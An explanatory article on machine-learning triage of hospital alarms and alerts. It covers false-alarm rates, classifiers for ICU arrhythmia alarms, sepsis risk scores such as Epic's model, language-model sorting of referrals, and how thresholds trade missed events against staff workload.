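# AI triage of alarms for short-staffed teams: missed alerts, alert fatigue and human oversight

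## Why can staff not answer every alarm?

Hospitals and industrial plants generate more alarms and alerts than the people on duty can look into. An alarm signals that a monitored value, such as a heart rate or the level in a tank, has crossed a limit. An alert is a notification that software sends to staff, often because a predicted risk is high. In AI triage, machine-learning models decide which alarms or cases staff see, in what order, or who receives them. Such models now suppress, delay, rank or route many alarms and alerts.

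A nurse might have four patients on bedside monitors. Each monitor tracks one patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a value leaves its set range. The nurse then has to stop the current task and work out the five things listed in ICU Management & Practice (2024): which patient it is, which device is sounding, how urgent it is, whether it needs action, and what action. Often that means walking to the bedside, looking at the patient and pressing a loose electrode back down. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* notes that alarms from different patients can also sound together, and intensive care nurses must then choose between them.

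A plant operator at a control-room console usually cannot leave to inspect the equipment. When a high-level alarm sounds for a storage tank, the operator acknowledges it and compares the flow into the tank with the flow out to check whether the level is really rising or the sensor has failed. The operator then closes a valve, starts a pump or radios a colleague outside, and watches for the level to fall. The liquid keeps rising in the meantime, so the operator has limited time to act. Because pipes link the equipment, one failure can also set off alarms throughout the connected system and cause an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them (commonly defined as more than ten in ten minutes).

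### False alarms, and true ones that need no action

A false alarm signals something that is not happening. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) includes a heart trace from a patient who was probably brushing their teeth. Six of the seven electrical views of the heart show what looks like a dangerous rhythm, and the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. The hospital's bedside screen routinely displayed only two of the views, and did not include the one with the normal heartbeat.

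Other alarms are accurate but require no intervention. In *Reduction of Clinical Alarms in the Paediatric Intensive Care Unit*, van de Ruit (2025) calls these nuisance alarms and gives the example of a child whose blood oxygen dips just below the limit and recovers unaided. If a ventilator and a monitor both sound for the same dip, one of the alarms is a duplicate. Drew and colleagues found an extreme case in a patient with a persistent irregular heart rhythm. The patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, but nobody had raised the alarm limit from 130. The monitor produced 15,433 alarms for high heart rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm. Over the six-day stay, the average was 211 alarms an hour.

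The term non-actionable covers both false alarms and nuisance alarms. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, take their definition from IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for medical alarm systems. Under that standard, an alarm is actionable if staff should intervene, within a time that depends on its priority, to prevent or reverse a patient's decline. Nurses cannot review millions of stored alarms, so researchers use treatment records to infer which were actionable. Klopfenstein and colleagues count a change in breathing support or medication soon after the alarm as an intervention, but not examining the patient or moving a misplaced sensor. An alarm is therefore classed as non-actionable if the nurse checked the patient and found nothing wrong. Estimates of the non-actionable share therefore vary, and *Improving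 the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* gives a range of roughly 72% to 99% from earlier observational studies.

### The scale

Later work still cites a count from March 2013, when Drew and colleagues stored every alarm from the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco university hospital for 31 days. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients in that time, and their monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day.

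Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the stored traces and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient accounted for 45% of these alarms, so the overall percentage may not reflect what is typical for a patient. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, were false, compared with 87% for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers, and 97% for an abnormally slow rhythm from the same chambers. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) uses a newer collection of 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms from three US hospitals, of which 3,596 (71%) were false.

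Recent counts do not show that monitors have become quieter. *Towards a Quieter ICU* (van Kekem, 2025) reports 635,717 audible alarms over 2,261 patient-days in a Dutch intensive care unit between December 2023 and October 2024, about 281 per patient per day. These patients were sicker than the unit's average and stayed longer, which may have raised the number. More than half of the alarms were technical, such as those for a detached sensor. Of the 51,742 clinical oxygen alarms that van Kekem could classify, 88.7% were non-actionable, meaning that staff recorded no increase in oxygen or breathing support within half an hour or that the signal was too poor to trust. The similarity to the San Francisco figure of 88.8% is a coincidence, because Drew and colleagues assessed whether alarms were correct, while van Kekem assessed whether staff acted on them.

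Emergency departments have the problem too. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) logged 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish hospitals, or 10 to 18 per nurse per hour. About 85% were technical. No one was assigned to watch the central screens. Almost all the staff they interviewed thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms, and one physician said the beeping continues when the nurse is away because the others assume it is someone else's problem.

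### One nurse, one shift

Suppose that a nurse has four patients who each set off audible alarms at the San Francisco rate, and that each alarm takes one minute. A 12-hour shift is half a day, so the sum is

187 alarms × 4 patients × ½ day × 1 minute = 374 minutes.

Answering the alarms would take the nurse six hours and 14 minutes, or 52% of the shift, before any washing, medication, paperwork or conversation with a family. At the Dutch rate of 281 alarms, the same nurse would need nine hours and 22 minutes, or 78% of the shift.

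The example is illustrative, and its alarm rates come from intensive care, where many nurses have only one or two patients. With two patients, the San Francisco figure falls to 187 minutes. The one minute per alarm is also a guess. Half of the audible alarms in van Kekem's data lasted less than nine seconds, so a nurse who waited would find that many had stopped, but could not know beforehand which ones would.

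Alarms also bunch together, which an average rate doesn't show. If alarms came at random at the rate in the example, about 40% of the time another would arrive during the minute the nurse spends on the current one. Real alarms cluster more than that, because washing and turning patients disturbs the sensors. In the Dutch unit, the median rate was 8.4 alarms per patient-hour on the morning shift and 4.9 at night.

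Some units have more than four patients per nurse. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (Masabo, Waswa and colleagues, 2026) describes a newborn unit in Nairobi with about 60 beds and an average of 13 nurses per shift. The oxygen sensors alone produced a median of nine audible alarms per monitored baby per hour. If every baby in the unit were monitored this way, each nurse would face about 42 alarms an hour, and answering them at a minute each would take 42 minutes. This projection is rough because the study covered only 49 babies.

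### Measuring a system that raises alarms

The same few quantities describe a bedside monitor, a tank sensor and a machine-learning model. The table below uses invented numbers for a system that scores 1,000 patients and alerts staff to 116 of them. Twenty of the 1,000 patients will get worse.

| | Patient gets worse | Patient does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System alerts** | 18 (caught) | 98 (false alerts) | 116 |
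| **System stays silent** | 2 (missed) | 882 (rightly left alone) | 884 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

- **Base rate** is how common the event is among everything the system scores: 20 in 1,000, or 2%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of real events that the system flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged: 882 of 980, or 90%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that turn out to be real events: 18 of 116, or about 16%.
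- **Threshold** is the score above which the system alerts.

A system that correctly classifies 90% of the patients who get worse and 90% of those who stay well still produces about five false alerts for every real one, because the patients who stay well outnumber the others by 49 to one. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were going to get worse, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 180 real alerts and 80 false ones, raising the positive predictive value to 69%. A low positive predictive value may therefore mean only that the event is rare, not that the detector is bad.

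Lowering the threshold makes the system alert on more patients, so it catches more real events and raises more false alerts. Van de Ruit explains that manufacturers and hospitals often configure monitor alarms for the highest sensitivity, at the expense of specificity, to avoid missing a patient in decline.

Most published alarm counts cover only the alerting row. Drew and colleagues checked alarms that had sounded, which gives a positive predictive value of about 11%. They did not search the quiet hours for events that the monitors had missed, so their study cannot give a sensitivity. (They call the 88.8% a false positive rate, a name that statisticians normally keep for the share of non-events that a system flags.)

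### How people respond

Alert fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alerts after exposure to many that needed no action. It is called alarm fatigue when the alerts are alarms. Automation bias is going by a system's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. Compliance is acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance is staying at ease when it doesn't.

A nurse who has heard a monitor sound for nothing all night may stop getting up for it, but still feel quite sure that the patient is stable when the monitor is silent.

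### The price of fewer alarms

Alarm overload has contributed to patient deaths. Drew and colleagues describe a 2010 death in which a monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. According to van de Ruit, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, documented 80 alarm-related deaths between 2009 and 2012.

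Drew and colleagues also cite warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration and a medical-device association about deaths after staff had silenced monitor alarms. Any method that removes alarms, by hand or by machine learning, carries the same danger because none can perfectly distinguish useful alarms from the rest.

*The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026) studied 526 patients who received hospital care at home. It compared alarms from fixed limits on vital signs, a standard early-warning score and a machine-learning model that looked for anomalies. The fixed limits produced 132 alarms per 1,000 patient-hours, of which 7.3% were associated with a change in the patient's care. The model produced 32 alarms per 1,000 patient-hours, 18.1% of them associated with a change in care, and the score produced 5, with 24.7% associated with a change.

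The paper, funded by the company Biofourmis, presents this as promising, and the alarms did become more informative. But multiplying the two sets of figures gives about ten useful alarms per 1,000 patient-hours from the fixed limits, six from the model and barely more than one from the score. Compared with the fixed limits, the model produced three-quarters fewer alarms but also two-fifths fewer useful ones. Several useful alarms may concern the same episode, so the share of episodes missed could be smaller.

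The harm from a missed alarm depends on what the alarm was for. Drew and colleagues found 168 true ventricular tachycardia alarms, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they came from six patients, five of whom died. A filter could silence most of these alarms without harm, provided it never silenced those 12.

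Researchers who build such filters have to decide how heavily to weigh a missed event against a false alarm. One scoring rule in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* divides the number of correct decisions by the sum of the correct decisions, the false alarms let through and five times the true alarms silenced. One missed event therefore counts as much as five false alarms. Applied to all 5,037 alarms in that collection, the rule gives 0.29 to a monitor that sounds every time and 0.33 to one that never sounds, a ranking no hospital would accept. A weight of five may be enough for comparing filters that already miss very little, but it is far too low for deciding how many missed events are acceptable.

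Alarms that nobody acts on can still carry information. Nurses whom van de Ruit interviewed at a Dutch children's hospital regarded some non-actionable alarms as early signs of trouble, and said that several in a short time could matter even when no single one did. They had little confidence in software that would pass on only the actionable alarms. Van de Ruit interviewed very few nurses, but their worry fits the point in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* that a lower alarm count is no gain if important signals arrive late, or if nurses have to watch patients more closely to make up for the missing alarms.

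## How does a machine-learning system sort alarms?

Machine-learning systems that sort alarms use different kinds of data, from heart traces to referral letters, but most follow the same steps. The software condenses the data into features, combines the features into a score and compares the score with a threshold. The result determines what staff see or hear. A bedside alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, shows how this works.

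### From signal to screen

*The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) defines ventricular tachycardia as five or more beats in a row from the lower chambers of the heart within 2.4 seconds. A loose electrode or a moving patient can produce a trace that looks the same. To tell the two apart, a classifier analyses signals from the seconds before the alarm. The classifier in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) uses the last ten seconds of up to 14 signals, measured 250 times a second. Most are electrical views of the heart. The other two track the pulse and the pressure in an artery, which a loose electrode does not affect.

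Features are numbers that summarise the signals. Engineers can choose them in advance. Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, calculated 103 for each alarm, including measures of how noisy the signals were and how closely they moved together. A neural network can also learn its own features. In Ramachandran's main model, software cuts the last minute before the alarm into six pieces and turns each into images of the frequencies present. One network condenses each piece to 1,280 numbers, and a second processes the six sets in order, because real rhythm disturbances tend to build up while sensor faults often appear abruptly. This model reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.54 using the 103 chosen features. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random real event above a random non-event, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

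The score estimates the chance that the alarm is real, from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.5, Ramachandran's model classed 288 of 340 false alarms as false, but it also classed 65 of 158 real alarms as false. A lower threshold would catch some of those 65 and let more false alarms through. Passing only the low-confidence cases to a nurse would not have helped much, because the model's confidence was above 80% in 85 of its 117 mistakes.

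The last steps are the action and the display. Van de Ruit describes the chain that Erasmus MC Sophia Children's Hospital in Rotterdam plans for its new building. The bedside monitor will show a visual signal but stay silent, and it will send each alarm to processing software, which could contain a machine-learning model. The software will forward the alarm to a nurse's handheld device. The nurse will accept or reject it, and the reply will go back to the monitor. If the devices stop receiving confirmations from each other, the bedside sound will come back on. This protects the patient if the connection breaks, but not if a model wrongly classes an alarm as unimportant.

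### Suppress, delay, rank or route

When a system suppresses an alarm, staff don't receive it at all. If the alarm was real, they don't know about the problem until another alarm sounds or someone checks the patient.

A system that delays an alarm holds it for a set time and drops it if the reading recovers. If the patient does need help, staff hear the alarm late by the length of the delay. Monitors already do this without machine learning. The manual for the Rotterdam monitors gives a delay of ten seconds for low oxygen and 14 seconds for breathing rate, but according to van de Ruit, an alarm for oxygen below 80% sounds at once. Machine learning can make the delay selective. Van de Ruit cites a model by Kalden and colleagues that predicts critical drops in oxygen, so that the system can delay less urgent alarms.

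Ranking changes the order of the queue but keeps every case in it. A patient ranked too low waits longer, and the harm depends on how long the queue is and whether anyone reaches the end of it.

Routing determines who receives the alarm. It can fail if that person is busy or has left the device on a desk and no colleague hears the alarm. The Rotterdam nurses currently work in open wards and told van de Ruit that they respond to every high-priority alarm, even when the patient isn't theirs. Single rooms and handheld devices will make the unit quieter, but could also stop nurses from hearing alarms for their colleagues' patients.

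*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* adds deferral for review as a middle option between passing an alarm on and suppressing it. The paper tested this only on stored alarms, so it does not show who would review the deferred alarms or how soon.

### Classifiers for monitor alarms

Much of the research on suppressing false heart alarms goes back to a public competition in 2015. PhysioNet, which publishes medical recordings for research, and the conference Computing in Cardiology invited teams to separate real from false alarms for five life-threatening rhythms. Clifford and colleagues collected 1,250 alarms from four hospitals in the US and Europe, released 750 for training and kept 500 hidden for testing. The organisers ran programs from 38 teams on the hidden alarms. In the real-time event, programs received only the five minutes of recordings before each alarm. In the second event, they also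 received the 30 seconds after the alarm.

The organisers scored each program with the rule that *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* later adopted:

Score = 100 × (TP + TN) ÷ (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

TP is the number of true alarms passed on, TN the false alarms suppressed, FP the false alarms passed on and FN the true alarms suppressed. Clifford and colleagues say they wanted an especially harsh penalty for suppressing life-threatening events, but give no clinical reason for the number five.

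The penalty is slightly weaker than it looks. The four counts add up to the total number of alarms, so the bottom of the fraction equals that total plus four times FN. Passing on one more false alarm or suppressing one more true alarm takes one from the top, but suppressing the true alarm also adds four to the bottom. At a score of 81, suppressing a true alarm lowers the score about 4.2 times as much as passing on a false one, and the ratio reaches five only near a perfect score. A team at that level could therefore raise its score by silencing five more false alarms, even if it also silenced one more alarm for a life-threatening rhythm.

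The winner of the real-time event scored 81.39, suppressing 88% of the false alarms and 8% of the true ones, or about 12 or 13 of the 157 real emergencies in the test set. The winner of the second event suppressed 80% of the false alarms and 1% of the true ones. The same team had suppressed 6% of the true alarms in real time, so waiting 30 seconds appears to have helped a great deal. However, only half of the test alarms had the extra data, and 1% of the true alarms in that half is about one alarm. Clifford and colleagues suggested reconsidering the US equipment standard, which expects a monitor to sound within ten seconds.

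The competition allowed at most three alarms of each type per patient, according to *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015). It therefore did not test how programs handle the common problem of a patient whose monitor sounds all night. The organisers warned that a program that learned from a patient's earlier alarms could carry a mistake about one alarm over to the next.

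Later researchers mostly use VTaC, the collection of 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues scored 85.08 on it with the same formula, about five points above the previous best real-time result they list. During training, their network also reconstructs the patient's arterial pressure using a simple physical model of blood flow. An electrical fault produces no matching pressure wave, so this discourages the network from mistaking faults for heartbeats. The team credits the physical model with most of the gain, but a version that reconstructed the pressure without it scored 84.16, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The higher-scoring version still suppressed about 4% of true alarms, or roughly six of the 137 in the test set.

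*Certified AI Triage* comes closer to what a hospital would want to know, because it sets a limit on harm first and then suppresses as many false alarms as that limit allows. With the threshold that gave the best challenge score, its model suppressed 82% of false alarms and 3% of true ones. When the paper required, with 95% confidence, that no more than 5% of the silenced alarms be real, the model suppressed 75% of false alarms and 1.5% of true ones, which was between one and three of the 137 true alarms in each of three training runs. With counts this small, two missed out of 137 is compatible with an underlying miss rate of up to about 5%.

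Such a guarantee requires many labelled alarms. For a single threshold fixed in advance, developers need at least 59 silenced alarms, none of them real, to show that no more than 5% of silenced alarms are real. If they try 59 thresholds and keep the best, one may pass by luck, so the paper's correction raises the minimum to 138 silenced alarms.

The guarantee also limits only the share of silenced alarms that are real, while the quantity that matters most to patients is the share of real alarms that the system silences. In repeated runs on the whole collection, the system silenced 105 of 4,323 real alarms with a 5% limit and 690, or 16%, with a 10% limit. In four of the 15 runs at the 5% limit, no threshold qualified and the system silenced nothing. The limit also applies to the average over all patients. Where the pulse signal was missing, 16 of 213 silenced alarms were real, or 7.5%, compared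 with 2.9% where all the signals were present.

| System | False alarms suppressed | True alarms suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 winner, real time (Clifford and colleagues) | 88% | 8% |
| 2015 winner, with 30 more seconds (Clifford and colleagues) | 80% | 1% |
| Ramachandran, 2015 training data | 85% | 41% |
| Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues, VTaC | about 87% | 4% |
| *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, VTaC, best-score threshold | 82% | 3% |
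| *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, VTaC, 5% limit | 75% | 1.5% |

The rows use different alarms, so small differences between the two collections mean little. *Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings* (Farayola, Michael and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher AUROC of 0.973, but Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues point out that its model uses data from after the alarm. The model still missed 6% of true alarms.

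### Risk scores from the patient record

A risk score creates new alerts, whereas a classifier for monitor alarms can only remove existing ones. Every few minutes, or whenever new data arrive, the scoring software uses the patient's latest vital signs and test results to estimate the chance of sepsis, cardiac arrest or another event in the coming hours.

An invented example with three measurements shows the arithmetic:

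z = −4 + 0.04 × (heart rate − 80) + 0.15 × (breathing rate − 16) + 0.8 × (lactate − 1)

Risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and this model assumes a normal value of 1 until the laboratory reports a result. At noon the patient has a heart rate of 90 and a breathing rate of 18, and the estimated risk is 3.6%. By four o'clock the heart rate is 115, the breathing rate is 24, and the risk is 20%. A lactate result of 2.5 then raises the risk to 45%. With a threshold of 30%, the alert appears only after the blood test, which a doctor probably ordered out of concern for the patient. A model of this kind can look accurate when tested on old records partly because it picks up what staff already suspected.

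A patient's score also changes little from one calculation to the next, so one sick patient could trigger dozens of alerts. To prevent this, the software can use a silencing window, a period after an alert when it holds back further alerts for that patient. The best-known example of such a score is Epic's sepsis model, which is built into the US company's records software. The model did worse in outside tests than the company had reported.

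Software can also forecast vital signs and raise an alarm based on the forecast. In a simulation with intensive care records, *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* found that its best forecasting network cut the false alarm rate by 38.4% compared with fixed limits, at a sensitivity of 84.6%, which means the network missed about 15% of events. The simulation did not include how staff respond or how busy they are.

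### Scans on a worklist

In radiology, the queue is a list of scans waiting for a doctor to read them. An image classifier scores each scan as it arrives, for instance a head scan for signs of bleeding in the brain, and moves it up the list if the score passes a threshold. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) includes this among nine stages of radiology work where researchers have applied AI. The system reorders the list without removing any scans, so a radiologist should still read every one. But a scan showing a different emergency may drop down the list as a classifier trained to find bleeding moves others up.

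El Rai and colleagues also warn that tests can overstate how well image classifiers perform. One scan consists of many cross-sections, and if some of a patient's images are in the training data and others are in the test data, the model can score well by recognising the patient. El Rai and colleagues did not check the studies they reviewed for this mistake.

### Referrals and messages

Language models can sort text, such as referral letters, without training on a hospital's own cases. The hospital writes its policy into the prompt, the instructions the model receives with each letter. Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, tested 23 models on 20 invented letters from family doctors to a clinic for joint and autoimmune diseases. Each model had to choose one of five categories, from "within one day" to "within 12 months". It did so three times for each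 letter with a short prompt, and again with a longer one. Four rheumatologists sorted the same letters independently and then agreed on reference answers.

With the short prompt, larger and more expensive models did better. The longer prompt, which explained the clinic's priorities and gave examples for most categories, nearly eliminated this difference. The standard deviation in accuracy between models fell from about 12 percentage points to about five. The best models matched the specialists on 18 of the 20 letters.

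With so few letters, 18 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The reference answers were also uncertain. All four rheumatologists agreed on the category for only half of the letters, and Roberts accepted either of two neighbouring categories as correct for eight of them. The models are also hard to compare with human triage because Roberts took the human figures from earlier studies in other settings.

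The average also doesn't show whether the models rated patients as too urgent or not urgent enough. Even with the longer prompt, some models, including otherwise strong ones, gave patients a less urgent category than the specialists had. That prompt told the model to choose the longest wait that would not endanger a patient's life or vital organs, and to ignore pain. This wording acts as a threshold, so a clinic that changed it would affect which patients wait. Roberts recommends setting up any real system to err towards urgency and having clinicians review the most urgent categories. That review would not catch an urgent patient whom the model had marked as routine.

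### Where the right answers come from

Developers need past cases with known answers, called labels, to train or test any of these systems. The labels usually come from experts, the treatment that followed or the eventual diagnosis.

Experts can label whether a rhythm was real because the answer is largely in the trace. For the 2015 competition, at least two annotators reviewed each alarm, and the organisers kept it only if two-thirds agreed that it was true or false. VTaC also leaves out alarms with uncertain labels. Classifiers used on a ward must handle these uncertain alarms too, so they may do worse there than in the published tests.

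Expert time is expensive, so some researchers try to reduce the number of examples that experts must label. *SL-S4Wave* (Wu, Deep and colleagues, 2026) first trains a network on unlabelled recordings. The network learns to produce similar features for a recording and a cleaned-up copy of it, and different features for recordings from different patients. It can then learn to classify alarms from fewer labelled examples.

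A later diagnosis can label a scan or a sepsis score, but it rarely shows exactly when the illness began. If staff respond to an early alert and prevent the event, the alert may look false in the record even though it was useful.

Data on whether an alarm was actionable is even harder to find. Klopfenstein and colleagues found no public dataset that recorded it. Kosonen (2025) reported a similar gap in *Personalizing alarms for patient monitoring in hospital settings with artificial intelligence* and built a machine-learning annotator to fill it. However, any mistakes the annotator makes will carry over to the models trained on its labels.

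### The Rotterdam project

Van de Ruit's project in Rotterdam aimed to classify each alarm in the children's intensive care unit as actionable or not at the moment it sounded. The project used treatment to label the alarms. The data covered heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and arterial pressure in 26 patients.

An oxygen alarm counted as actionable if staff changed the oxygen supply or the ventilator settings within 30 minutes. For a blood pressure alarm, staff had to change certain heart drugs or fluids. A breathing alarm counted if another alarm sounded within a minute before or after it. Alarms within 2% of their limit did not count, and van de Ruit did not label heart rate alarms. By these rules, 13% of the alarms were actionable.

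Four types of model were then used to predict the labels from 48 features. The most sensitive, a decision tree using the last half-minute of data, had a sensitivity of 48%, a specificity of 51% and an AUROC of 0.53. Out of 100 alarms, 13 of them actionable, it would pass on about 49, including six of the actionable ones. Tossing a coin for each alarm would give almost the same result. Longer stretches of data and other types of model did not help.

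Van de Ruit puts much of the blame on the labels. A nurse may have raised the oxygen for an unrelated reason 25 minutes after an alarm. If tired staff overlooked an alarm that needed treatment, the rules labelled it non-actionable, so a model trained on those labels would learn to silence similar alarms. The signals may also lack the necessary information. Median blood oxygen in the three minutes before an alarm was 94% for both actionable and non-actionable alarms, and nurses said they anticipate alarms from the handover and from how restless a child is. The study cannot separate these explanations, and its 26 patients gave the models little data to learn from.

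Two simpler changes looked more promising. In data from 63 patients, lowering the oxygen limit by 2% would have prevented about half of the low-oxygen alarms, and waiting two seconds longer before sounding an alarm would have prevented more than a fifth of the oxygen alarms. Van de Ruit did not count how many of those alarms mattered. The two nurses who discussed the changes thought they were feasible for stable patients staff knew well, but risky for acutely ill or unfamiliar ones.

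## How many alerts will a model raise, and how many can staff check?

The threshold on a risk score affects how many alerts staff receive, just as the oxygen limit on a Rotterdam monitor affects how many alarms a nurse hears. The number of alerts also depends on how accurate the model is, how common the event is and how often the software calculates a score. Several recent tests of Epic's sepsis model report enough detail to calculate the number of alerts and compare it with the time staff have to check them.

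### A thousand hospital stays

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, according to the company. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 31,951 stays at the three Tufts hospitals near Boston. The software hid the scores from staff during the test, so alerts could not influence treatment. Patients developed sepsis in 1,049 of the stays, or 3.3%. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%.

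In 1,000 such stays, about 33 patients develop sepsis and 967 do not:

- True alerts: 33 × 0.62 ≈ 20
- False alerts: 967 × 0.124 ≈ 120
- Missed cases: 33 − 20 = 13

Staff would receive alerts for 140 patients, and only one in seven of those patients would develop sepsis.

Before any alert, the odds that a patient will develop sepsis are 33 to 967, or about 1 to 29. The model flags 62% of patients with sepsis and 12.4% of those without it, so an alert raises the odds fivefold, to about 1 to 6. For half the alerts to be right, an alert would have to raise the odds 29-fold. If the model still caught 62% of sepsis cases, it could then flag only 2.1% of patients without sepsis. Catching more cases would help much less. If the model caught all 33 and still flagged 12.4% of the others, 22% of its alerts would be right.

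The Tufts hospitals had about 415 stays a day, so about 58 patients a day would have triggered an alert. Assuming one alert per patient and 15 minutes per check, which is a guess, staff would need about 14.5 hours a day across the three hospitals. They would spend more than 12 of those hours on patients who never develop sepsis.

### The same model at other hospitals

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 stays, including emergency visits, at four US health systems. Each system had adjusted Epic's model to its own past patients, whereas Tufts had used the general version. Staff at the four systems also received the alerts. To compare the systems, Wong and colleagues found the threshold at each that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

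| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged per 1,000 stays (calculated) | about 190 | about 150 | about 85 | about 55 |

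Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37. Emory's staff would have received more alerts than they needed to catch that share if they had used Michigan's threshold, and Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's. A single recommended threshold, such as 25, therefore produces a different miss rate and workload at each hospital.

MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland that treats many poor and uninsured patients, had the best AUROC and specificity. But its alerts were right less often than Oregon's, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Its staff also had about a third as many patients to check, so a low positive predictive value does not always mean a heavy workload.

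Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital than sepsis that develops on a ward. Most cases began in the emergency department at Emory and MetroHealth, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon.

The study counted patients as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. Because the alerts were live, they may have prompted some of those orders, so a false alert could have been counted as a true one. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis before the model could score them reliably.

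A test without live alerts gave similar figures, so this effect is less likely to have been large. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained version of the model silently on 198,494 stays at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.89, and at 60% sensitivity, 20% of alerts were correct.

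Dutta and colleagues also checked the scores against three definitions of sepsis. Under the usual research definition, 2.9% of patients had sepsis, and 11.4% of alerts were correct at a threshold that balanced sensitivity with specificity. Under the definition that the US government uses to judge hospital quality, only 1.2% of patients had sepsis. The AUROC rose to 0.94, but the share of correct alerts fell to 6.8%, which a hospital could not have predicted from the AUROC alone.

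Epic's first sepsis model did worse in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference in AUROC to how Epic defined sepsis during development. Epic had used billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to find cases that doctors had already recognised.

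At Michigan, the second model is much better than the first. It catches 60% of sepsis cases instead of 33%, with about the same share of correct alerts (13% compared with 12%), even though sepsis was less common among its patients. The two studies defined sepsis differently, but Wong and colleagues also ran both models on the same patients. When both models were set to catch 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the first model's alerts were correct, depending on the hospital, compared with 13% to 26% of the second's.

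### One result per stay, or one per score

The results so far count each stay as one test. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86.

They then judged the same model hour by hour. Starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. On average, the AUROC was 0.62 and 4% of alerts were right, or about 24 false alerts for every true one.

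Two invented patients show how the same scores can give such different results when alerts are counted by stay or by hour. The first patient stays for ten days and never develops sepsis, but has a score above 25 for two days. That is one false alert counted by stay and about 48 counted by hour. The second patient's score crosses the threshold in hour 40 and stays above it until sepsis begins in hour 60. That is one success counted by stay, but 12 false alerts and eight true ones counted by hour, because the first 12 hourly alerts come more than eight hours before sepsis.

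The base rate is also lower. At Tufts, 3.3% of patients developed sepsis during their stay, but at most moments the chance of developing it within the next eight hours was far smaller. Almost three-quarters of the cases began in the first 12 hours.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by stay makes the model look better than it is. Counting this way ignores any false alerts that patients with sepsis triggered earlier in their stay. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger one, because their median stay was under five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis.

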